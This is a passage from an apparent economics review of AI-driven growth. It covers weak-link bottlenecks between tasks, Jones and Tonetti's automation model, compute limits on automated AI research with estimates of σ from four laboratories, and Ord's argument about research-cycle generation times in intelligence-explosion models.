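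new output / old output = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − s). Computers' share of American value added peaked at about 4% around 2000, so perfecting everything they did would have raised output by about 4.2%. If the perfected tasks account for half of all costs, output doubles. The gains depend heavily on σ.

| Tasks made infinitely productive | Cost share s | Gain at σ = 0.2 | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 | Gain at σ = 0.75 |
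|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Computers at their peak | 4% | 1% | 1.8% | 4.2% | 13% |
| A third of the economy | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of the economy | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3 and treat cognitive labour (anything a remote worker could do at a computer) as a third of the economy. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites the published version of Jones's essay, where replacing all cognitive labour, counted as half of all inputs, raises output by 19%. The formula gives 19% at σ = 0.2. The blogger, who manages the journal that published the essay, takes the calculation as a reason to expect modest effects for a decade or two.

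Computer scientists know the 1/(1 − s) case as Amdahl's law, a 1967 result about running programs on parallel processors. *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* applies it to professional work, where a job can become at most four times as fast if a quarter of it can't be sped up. A processor reaches that limit by using the time it saves for the remaining work, much as Baumol's factory workers moved into concert halls.

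The ceiling formula holds fixed the people and machines in the remaining tasks, so it assumes that anyone whose work AI takes over does nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that all the freed inputs could move, and were as productive in the remaining tasks as the inputs already there. The remaining tasks would then have 1/(1 − s) times as many inputs, and the exponent would become −1/(1 − σ), the same as in Aghion, Jones and Jones's result on automation. Perfecting a third of the economy at σ = 0.3 would then add 78% to output instead of 19%. Perfecting half of it at σ = 0.5 would quadruple output instead of doubling it. The gain would probably fall between the case where no inputs move and the case where all of them do, because accountants need time to retrain as electricians and don't bring land or buildings with them.

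The formula also fixes the list of tasks that machines do. If people used infinitely good software only where they already use software, it would add at most about 2% at σ = 0.5. Much of the value of cheap software would come from automating tasks that no software does today, which a calculation with a fixed list can't include. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the formula as a preliminary step toward a model in which the list grows.

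### How strongly tasks complement each other

Economists have few direct measurements of σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which nearly always find values below 1. They cite a survey estimate of about 0.3 and individual estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. When labour becomes expensive, firms also hand more tasks to machines, so capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat these estimates as upper limits on σ.

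Davidson's 2023 takeoff model already had weak links, but they constrained output less because it set σ at 2/3. Lowering σ to 0.3 would cut his limit on output when AI automates half of all tasks from eightfold to 2.7-fold. Both models contain the mechanism but differ in the value of σ. The evidence favours the lower value for small changes, but is a weaker guide to extreme ones because the estimates come from ordinary movements in wages and the cost of capital. Nobody has observed how an economy substitutes between tasks when some of them cost almost nothing.

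Computers are the closest example of such a case. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, although a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have grown as it got cheaper.

With σ = 0.3 and a fixed set of uses, a price decline of just 10% a year relative to everything else would have cut computing's share from 4.3% to about 1% in two decades. The share fell much less, which suggests that companies kept finding new tasks for computers. So the same statistic supports both the weak-link argument and the idea that cheap machines spread to new work.

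### What automation contributed in the past

Jones and Tonetti mainly measure how much automation contributed to past growth. They explain total factor productivity, which is output per unit of combined capital and labour. They use government data on American private business from 1950 to 2023 and on agriculture from 1950 to 2021. Their data on computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software publishing run from 1987 to 2017.

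In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a person. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because machines improve at the task faster than people would have. To separate the two rates of improvement, they need to know how many tasks firms automated each year. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

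In private business, the productivity of labour, as the model defines it, grew by 2.3% a year. People crowding into fewer tasks contributed 1.7%/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4% a year, which leaves roughly −0.1% for people getting better at their tasks and every other source of progress. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year, so improvements in machines must account for the rest. Capital averaged about 35% of costs, so machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

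Jones and Tonetti then imagine that automation had stopped in the first year of the data while machines and people kept improving as they did in reality. Their figures are lower limits.

| Sector | Automation stops in | Machines' lead over people, points a year | Productivity growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 3.6 | 87% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 3.2 | 28% |
| Computers | 1987 | 9.5 | 20% |
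| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 5.5 | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 8.5 | 50% |
| Software publishing | 1987 | 3.8 | 50% |

The figure for private business is higher than the others mainly because automation stops there 37 years earlier than in most of the other sectors, so the losses have longer to build up. This figure fits the weak-link argument well. Better machines for the tasks of 1950 would have raised output only as far as the ceiling, and growth continued because machines took over more of the slow tasks.

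These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions and measurements behind them. The calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate next tend to be the ones where labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex calculation, are often easy for machines, and vice versa. They call their use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement". Halving the automation rate obtained from ChatGPT cuts the machines' lead in private business from 3.6 points to 0.1, and makes it negative in software. The lost growth in private business also depends on σ. It falls to 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, and a loss above 100% would mean that productivity fell.

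Jones and Tonetti warn that the version dated 29 March 2026 is preliminary and that its numbers may change. Their estimate of the machines' lead across the sectors has already changed, from 5 points or more in January to 3 in the March version. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a seminar they gave in February, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

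### Simulating the next century

Jones and Tonetti project future growth with a model in which automation leads to more automation. A fixed fraction of output pays for research, which adds to the stock of ideas. Ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become cheaper than people for more tasks. Output then rises, and more money goes to research. The model sets the returns to research, r, at 1/3, as Bloom and colleagues estimated.

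Jones and Tonetti run two scenarios. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically in private business. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which raises the gap to 9.5 points. Each scenario can end with machines doing every task, with people permanently keeping 3% of tasks, or with the human share shrinking towards zero without reaching it.

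If past trends continue, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income is about 3% above its old trend in 2040 and 13% above it in 2060. The three scenarios look the same for 75 years. Growth then explodes if machines take over every task. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. They chose that rate by introspection, to be consistent with the low figures in their historical data.

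In the fast scenario, by contrast, growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In newer slides from May, Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-run doubling of transistors on a chip, and shows growth reaching 13%. The March simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about double the actual rate, so it is more useful as an illustration of what widespread computer-like progress could do than as a forecast from the economy's present position.

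Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single number, Φ, which works like the sum of loop strengths in Davidson and colleagues' network. Growth explodes when Φ is above 1. They give a rough formula in terms of the automation rate x, which is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + x/(1 − σ)) / 3%

The 0.5% is people's own improvement and the 3% is total output growth, including population growth. Φ is 0.95 in the slow scenario and 2.06 in the fast one. With so much feedback, even the slow scenario would eventually reach 19% annual growth, but only after an extremely long time.

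The slow scenario's Φ is just below 1, but this depends on uncertain inputs. Putting σ = 0.5 into the rough formula gives a Φ of about 1.3, and halving the automation rate gives about 0.6. Even if Φ were slightly above 1, little would change within a lifetime. In a simplified version of the model, the time until income becomes infinite is 1/((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate). With Φ at 1.1 and growth starting at 2%, that is 500 years. At the fast scenario's values it is 23 years, and the full simulation takes about 40 because the weak links have to disappear first.

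AI can have large effects even if growth is as slow as in these simulations. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also points out that weak links can make harm arrive sooner than benefits, because improving a chain means strengthening nearly every link, while damaging one link can be enough to break it. For example, somebody could use AI to hack the financial system.

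### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that a growth economist from ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. In the model, one stock of ideas raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. Coey also doubts that the exponents in the ideas equation will stay the same when AI helps scientists find earlier work and choose what to try next.

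The point about bottlenecks is less damaging than it looks, because companies have always aimed research at expensive labour, and the historical automation rate of 1.7% already reflects that research. The point would matter if AI made such research succeed more often than before. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third input that grows with investment. But machines in the model can already replace people completely in any task they can do. Digital workers would change the forecast only if they could do tasks that existing machines can't, or could do them sooner, and either would be a change in the automation rate.

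Coey's last suggestion, a deeper change to the model, is to let AI make people better at human tasks. Jones and Tonetti rule this out by assuming that each task uses either machines or people. If AI advice helped a nurse or an electrician work faster every year, productivity growth in the slowest tasks would no longer be stuck at 0.5%. Economic growth could then stay well above that rate even if people kept some tasks forever.

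Davidson and colleagues' finding that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation spreads fast enough raises the question of how fast that must be. The task equations give an answer. When σ is below 1, the fraction f that sets each loop's strength is AI's share of research costs, not its share of tasks. That share falls as AI labour becomes abundant, just as the computer share did, and rises when AI takes over new tasks. Once AI does most of the tasks, the two effects roughly cancel if

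rate at which human tasks disappear = (1 − σ) × growth of AI labour relative to human labour

Each time AI labour doubles, the number of human tasks has to fall by 29% if σ = 0.5, or by 38% if σ = 0.3. If automation keeps up this pace, the loops keep their strength and growth can keep accelerating. If automation falls behind for long, f drops below the level needed for an explosion.

A high initial AI share of research costs doesn't help much. Suppose AI accounts for half of research costs in every sector, well above the 13% that Davidson and colleagues' simpler calculation requires. If AI took over no further tasks and σ were 0.3, its share would fall to 13% by the time AI labour had grown 2.3-fold. At σ = 0.5, that would take 6.7-fold growth. The original thresholds are therefore safe only while automation keeps spreading. If AI labour doubled every year and σ were 0.3, AI would have to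 take over 38% of the remaining human tasks each year, about twenty times the historical rate in private business.

That comparison isn't a refutation, because machines' abilities improved much more slowly during most of those decades than AI labour would grow in an explosion. In both groups' models, faster progress in machines itself leads to more automation. Weak links therefore delay an explosion if machines can eventually do every task, and can prevent one if some essential tasks always need people.

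### The last tasks

The main disagreement is over how soon machines will do the remaining human tasks, especially the physical ones. Jones and Tonetti say people may keep doing some of these tasks for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom.

The blogger Bayesian Investor replied in July 2026 that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of these tasks growth depends on. The blogger expects robots to match a typical worker at general physical labour around the end of the decade, and economic growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view σ soon stops mattering, because people would no longer be the weak link and other limits, such as energy, would take their place. The blogger thinks the arrival date of general-purpose robots explains nearly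 all of the disagreement with Jones, whose slow scenario implies that machines won't match people at general labour until the 2040s or later.

The reply is right that Jones and Tonetti's data cover little of recent AI, because their series end between 2017 and 2023, before most of the progress in systems that can learn many kinds of task. The reply's evidence about robots is weaker. Bayesian Investor cites two research projects on robot dexterity and METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete. METR's tasks are mainly software work, so fast progress on them doesn't show that robots will soon rewire buildings. The history of self-driving cars is a reason for more caution. They completed a desert race organised by DARPA, an American military research agency, in 2005, and Jones notes that the technology has taken more than twenty years since then. But driving software was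 built for one task. If robots can carry over what they learn from one job to the next, the remaining physical tasks might be automated at around the same time instead of one by one.

Growth also depends on which tasks still need people. If robots could mine, build, make chips and assemble more robots, the supply of machines could accelerate even with people still teaching every kindergarten class. Spending would shift towards teaching and care, as Baumol's argument predicts, and this would hold down growth in measured output while factories and computing expanded very quickly. If construction or chipmaking still needed people, the supply of machines would grow more slowly. The tasks that limit GDP can therefore differ from those that limit the number of AI researchers.

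In the slow scenario, GDP looks the same under all three outcomes for 75 years, so it would give little early warning of which one is coming. The automation rate should change sooner. ChatGPT estimates that it has been fairly stable in private business since 1950, at around 2% a year, with a slight slowdown since 2000. In software it has risen substantially, to more than 4%.

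## Computing power as a limit on automated AI research

Computing power is a bottleneck in AI research. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a language model will improve it. They have to train a model, usually a small one, with the change and measure the result, which takes chips. If a company suddenly had a million automated researchers but no extra chips, most of them would have to wait to run their experiments.

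This is the compute bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion. One answer is that a million researchers would choose and run their experiments far more efficiently, so progress would still be fast. The second step of the objection is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once the researchers are using a fixed stock of chips as efficiently as they can, progress slows.

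A task that only people can do stops limiting AI research once machines learn to do it. But however capable AI becomes, chips stay scarce until somebody builds more of them, which takes time.

### Three kinds of compute

Papers on this subject use "compute" for three things. Training compute produces the models that a company releases. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as automated researchers. Experimental compute is used for trial runs, from small tests of an algorithm to large models that are never released. A laboratory can often move chips from one use to another, but the effects of a shortage depend on which kind of compute is short.

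Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute for the final training of released models and 90% for experiments. They found no figures for what share of compute laboratories use for inference in research. That share is probably rising fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If the stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

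The simplest takeoff equations include only inference compute. They convert chips into AI researchers who need no other inputs, and the condition r > 1 follows from this assumption. Tadepalli (2026) acknowledges this restriction in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and says that his model can't show when a shortage of experimental or training compute would prevent an explosion. Other models, including Davidson's 2023 model, do include experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes experimental compute a separate input and holds it constant. The dispute over these models is about the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experimental compute.

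### The ceiling for a laboratory

Suppose a laboratory spends half its research budget on compute and half on staff. By the ceiling formula for weak links, even unlimited research labour could multiply its research output by at most 2 if σ is 0.5, and by at most 16 if σ is 0.8. The table also shows how quickly output approaches the ceiling as labour increases while compute stays fixed.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
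|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.5 | 8.3 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.0 | 13 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5 | 16 | 32 | No limit |

The ceiling also depends on compute's share of the budget. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, start from OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which puts compute's share at 59%. The share rises to about 75% if they count only research staff and include their equity and a broader set of research costs. They settle on two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling at σ = 0.8 from 16 to 5.

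Progress can still surge when research output has a ceiling. In the ideas equation, 16 times as much research effort makes progress 5.3 times as fast if λ is 0.6. If β is 0.5, growth would then slow to its original pace after about five doublings of A, when the software would be nearly 30 times as efficient. If σ is 0.5, the surge would end after little more than one doubling.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition r > 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r must exceed 1 divided by labour's share of the budget, so it must exceed 2 when compute takes half the budget and 3 when compute takes two-thirds. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires β to be negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. They consider this fairly implausible,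 because a constant number of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

### Davidson's reply

Researchers at Epoch AI made the objection using σ = 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates for other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, but that σ in AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1.

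Some of his reasons concern the quality of those estimates. Economists find σ hard to measure, and their data usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by factors of thousands. This is a good reason to distrust 0.7, but the error could go in either direction, so it doesn't support a higher value.

Davidson also notes that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might make that adjustment in days or weeks. But finding new research methods is itself research, and it may require experiments on the same scarce chips. Davidson gives the extreme example of having so many AI researchers that they could simulate an experiment by doing its arithmetic in their heads. He accepts that this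 isn't practical. It also wouldn't save chips, because an AI system would use far more compute to reason through the arithmetic than the experiment would have needed.

Another reason is that economists measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was six times, though none of them has seen such a laboratory. If that is right, σ can't be as low as 0.5, where the ceiling is 2. In the equations, extra intelligence that counts only as extra labour reaches the same ceiling as extra workers. To exceed that ceiling, it has to make each experiment more informative.

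Davidson lists ways this could happen, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better, stopping unpromising ones early and optimising every part of the software. He finds it implausible that unlimited, maximally intelligent labour would speed up progress less than tenfold, and doubts any limit below thirtyfold. He bases his range of σ mainly on that judgement, which he formed partly in conversations with AI researchers. He is right that a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment, so manufacturing is a poor guide. But several of the savings he lists can be made only once. For example, a laboratory that already stops every failing experiment early can't save the same compute again next year.

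His last reason is that AI can improve by many routes, and a laboratory can concentrate on the ones that need the least compute. It might collect better data or improve scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. Cunningham and colleagues explain why such progress may be only a temporary "growth spurt". As in Amdahl's law, when two processes use equal resources, reducing one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency. Some routes also have low limits. For instance, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can improve at most twofold. The easy routes would prevent a bottleneck for long only if laboratories kept finding new ones.

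Davidson thinks the exact value of σ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. It seems to matter sooner in the table, where a thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research output by 32 at σ = 1 but by only 10 at σ = 0.83. He was still cautious, giving a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year.

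### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to replace the manufacturing figures with a measurement from AI research. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data cover the whole period for DeepMind but only the last two years for DeepSeek, so there were just 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year.

Their method depends on how companies respond to prices. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will use much more compute per employee. In logarithms,

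ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and p the price of compute. The slope of the line is σ.

Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. They took wages from the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites, visa records and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the cost of renting the chips each company probably used that year, adjusted for the chips' speed. No data series existed for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company and year.

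This first version gave σ = 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The standard error was 0.34, or 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allowed for their uncertainty about the data.

The second version starts from the idea that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. A test that was informative for GPT-2 may reveal little about a model trained with thousands of times as much compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for,

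E = x K/T

where T is the compute used for training and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the full training run is good enough, x is 1,000. The regression then has an extra term:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) ln T + constant

This gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for data uncertainty. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

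The answer reverses because the two versions use different prices for compute. Over the decade, a unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. The laboratories also spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. That growing share implies that they were using compute to replace other inputs if its price fell, but that they found it hard to do without if its price rose.

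Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first version were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ. That is weak evidence for the second version. Research compute is a fixed third of training compute in their data, so training compute appears on both sides of the second equation. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation, but this overlap guarantees some of that close fit. The fixed ratio also makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. If the true ratio was always nine to one, as the later estimate for OpenAI's compute might suggest, the mistake would affect only the regression's constant. Whitfill and Wu warn that if the ratio changed over the years, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

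The first estimate is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold in their theory, while the original estimate is above it. The estimate from the second version stays near or below zero in every check. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

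### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Davidson had anticipated the second version in his reply. He argued that chips matter to research because they run experiments, and that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever σ is. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and the condition for an explosion is again r > 1, as it would be without a bottleneck.

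The number of near-frontier experiments doesn't grow in this way. Better algorithms improve the largest training run as much as they improve the experiment, so an experiment that needs 1% of the largest run's compute still needs 1% afterward. With fixed hardware and a fixed split between training and research, the number of such experiments stays the same unless x rises. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments that keep shrinking relative to the best models.

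Forethought published two arguments from Davidson that they can. The first is that AI researchers may get better at extrapolating. The second is that algorithmic progress did not slow over the previous ten years, even though the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which reduced the number of near-frontier experiments that anyone could run. This is hard to reconcile with a σ near zero, because extra researchers could not then have made up for the missing experiments.

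The historical argument applies less well to a future in which hardware stops growing, because growth in compute may have produced some of the past progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency improved by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers who kept scaling up to the frontier, while smaller developers saw gains much closer to those from hardware. Cunningham and colleagues give the same research group's results as yearly rates for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If new algorithms work best on models larger than any trained before, a freeze on hardware would remove one source of past progress.

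Dependence on scale also makes good ideas harder to recognise. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* notes that an innovation that transforms a very large model can look unimpressive in a small test. Researchers may therefore not learn its value until they commit a lot of compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) summarises similar research by his team at the University of Chicago, which found that the algorithms that most improve capabilities at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This evidence counts against a rapid rise in x. It applies less to scaffolding and other improvements that developers add after training, which they can often test without retraining a large model.

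### Testing the bottleneck directly

Ho and Whitfill argue that further analysis of historical data won't resolve the dispute. Nobody recorded the inputs to research properly, and ideas from universities helped the laboratories without appearing in their budgets. The usual equations also come from economies where inputs grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill would instead give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much innovation each budget allows. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much apparent software progress really comes from better data. They acknowledge that checking a result at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

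*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), an experiment published in October 2026, tests one part of Davidson's reply, the claim that AI could choose experiments better. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each participant proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming. Every attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best human attempt at each problem set the standard.

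The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, reached an equal score with 2.3 times less compute, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. For a whole laboratory, a multiplier of that size would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments, which would raise the ceiling on research output by the same factor but not remove it. The multiplier's growth matters more than its current size. Among leading models it had doubled every three months since December 2025, and if that continued at frontier scale, the ceiling could rise fast enough to stop limiting research.

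There are reasons to doubt that it would. The problems had quick feedback and results that were easy to check, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether the solutions worked on larger models. Their other measure, the quality of the final result regardless of compute, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. The 40 hours also excluded the compute that the AI used to think, which on fixed hardware would leave fewer chips for the experiments.

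*PrimeScientist* (2026) reports a smaller saving. Its automated research system plans its attempts before running them. It made 112 attempts on six tasks, compared with 158 for another system, and its results were comparable or better. Like TasteVal, this measures how well an AI system uses its experiments. Neither study varied labour and compute separately, which is necessary to estimate σ.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories to give teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggested using AI labour in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The survey would be cheapest but probably couldn't settle the question. If compute is half the budget, doubling the staff raises research output by 33% at σ = 0.5,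 39% at σ = 0.8 and 41% at σ = 1, and no manager could reliably tell those apart. With AI labour, an experimenter could increase the workforce a hundredfold, which would multiply predicted output by 2, 5 and 10, differences large enough to measure.

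## Time lags in research cycles and construction

Two diseases can have the same R, the number of people each case infects, and still spread at very different speeds. Suppose R is 2 for both, but people pass one disease on after 5 days and the other after 10. Starting from a single case, the faster disease goes through six rounds of infection in 30 days, with 64 new cases in the sixth. The slower one goes through three rounds, with 8 new cases in the third. After 60 days the figures are 4,096 and 64.

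Epidemiologists call the 5 or 10 days the generation time. It determines how fast an epidemic grows, and therefore how long people have to respond. It doesn't determine whether the epidemic grows, since preventing slightly more than half of infections would make either disease die out. It also affects the value of R implied by a given growth rate. If new cases double every 5 days, R is 2 when the generation time is 5 days but 4 when it is 10.

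In takeoff models, R is the strength of a feedback loop. If a 1% boost to AI research returns as a 1.2% boost after one trip around the loop, the boost doubles after about 3.8 trips. This takes just under a year if each trip lasts three months and 19 years if each lasts five years, even though the condition for an explosion is the same in both cases.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses "generation time" for the time it takes to complete one cycle of any loop in which AI improves AI, even if the loop doesn't produce distinct generations of systems. He argues that modellers have neglected generation time, and that including it makes a singularity much harder to reach.

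### Singularities need ever shorter cycles

In the ideas equation, every small improvement in A speeds up research immediately, so the gains compound continuously. Real improvements come in steps, because somebody has to find a better training method, train a model with it and put it to work before the model can contribute to the next improvement.

If each cycle takes at least three months, only a finite number can finish by any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount to A, so A is always finite, however large those amounts are.

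A singularity requires infinitely many cycles before some fixed date, which is possible only if the cycles shrink quickly enough. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on, they add up to 2 years, so infinitely many fit into that time. If every cycle lasts three months, only eight fit. Cycles that last 1 year, then 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly to have a finite total, although more than 12,000 of them fit into the first ten years.

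The gains must also add up without limit, which is a much easier condition to meet. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough even though they shrink, but gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on never total more than 2, so A would level off however many cycles there were. Ord proves that the two conditions together are necessary and sufficient, so exceeding one can't make up for missing the other.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. This model has a singularity even though progress comes in steps, because the time each step takes keeps halving. It assumes that ideas don't get harder to find and that factories can speed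 up as much as the researchers do.

A falling doubling time isn't enough to make A infinite in finite time. If each three-month cycle multiplies A by more than the cycle before, the doubling time falls towards zero, but A always stays finite because the generation time is still three months.

### Growth can still be extremely fast

Even if research cycles rule out a singularity, the growth rate can keep rising. In an extreme version of the ideas equation, λ = 1, β = 0 and AI does all the research on fixed hardware, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A. If that rate starts at 100% a year, A reaches infinity after exactly one year in the continuous equation. With three-month cycles, A is only 3.7 times its starting value after one year, but 3,200 times after two years and about 10^47 times after three. Some physical limit would intervene long before A grew that much, and the cycle time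 would delay reaching that limit by only a year or so.

With more moderate returns, the cycle time matters even less at first. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the values that produced a slow acceleration in the basic model. It gives times as multiples of the first doubling time in the continuous equation, and each cycle lasts a quarter of that doubling time.

| Doublings of A | Continuous equation | Fixed cycles |
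|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| 20 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| 30 | 13.1 | 15.7 |
| Infinitely many | 14.9 | Never |

When the continuous equation reaches infinity, the version with fixed cycles has A at about 100 million times its starting value. The small gap between the two versions after ten doublings is partly due to calibration. With the same δ, the first doubling takes 9% longer with fixed cycles, so a modeller who fitted both versions to the same past progress would find a smaller gap.

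The comparison depends on the ratio of cycle length to doubling time. If software efficiency doubles once a year, the cycles in the table last three months. If it doubles every month, they last about a week, and a three-month training run would slow progress from the start. A parameter fitted to past data can't account for this, because the lag was then a much smaller fraction of the doubling time.

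Ord thinks it very unlikely that people or AI could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. In the scenario he finds plausible, growth speeds up while automation shortens the cycles, settles at a fast exponential rate once they can't get any shorter, then levels off as A approaches a ceiling. The exponential stage requires every cycle to improve A by the same percentage, which a minimum cycle time doesn't guarantee. Depending on the returns to research, growth could instead keep accelerating or slow down.

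Ord's argument therefore corrects the shape of the curve near the singularity, which few modellers took literally. It is a much weaker reason to expect slow progress, and Ord doesn't present it as one. He points out that a steady rate ten times that of the human-only path would bring a decade of progress every year, which could also be dangerous. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and for the later stage in which models learn from tasks with checkable answers.

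### Training time

Eth and Davidson (2025) had considered part of this problem before Ord's paper, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They treat training time as one of two major obstacles, alongside the shortage of compute for experiments. They argue that better algorithms also make training more efficient, so each new model could take less time to train than the last. They acknowledge that their continuous variables should grow in small steps, and they accept in a footnote that hardware limits how fast software can improve, since signals take time to travel through chips. They therefore accept a minimum cycle time in principle, but their equations don't include one.

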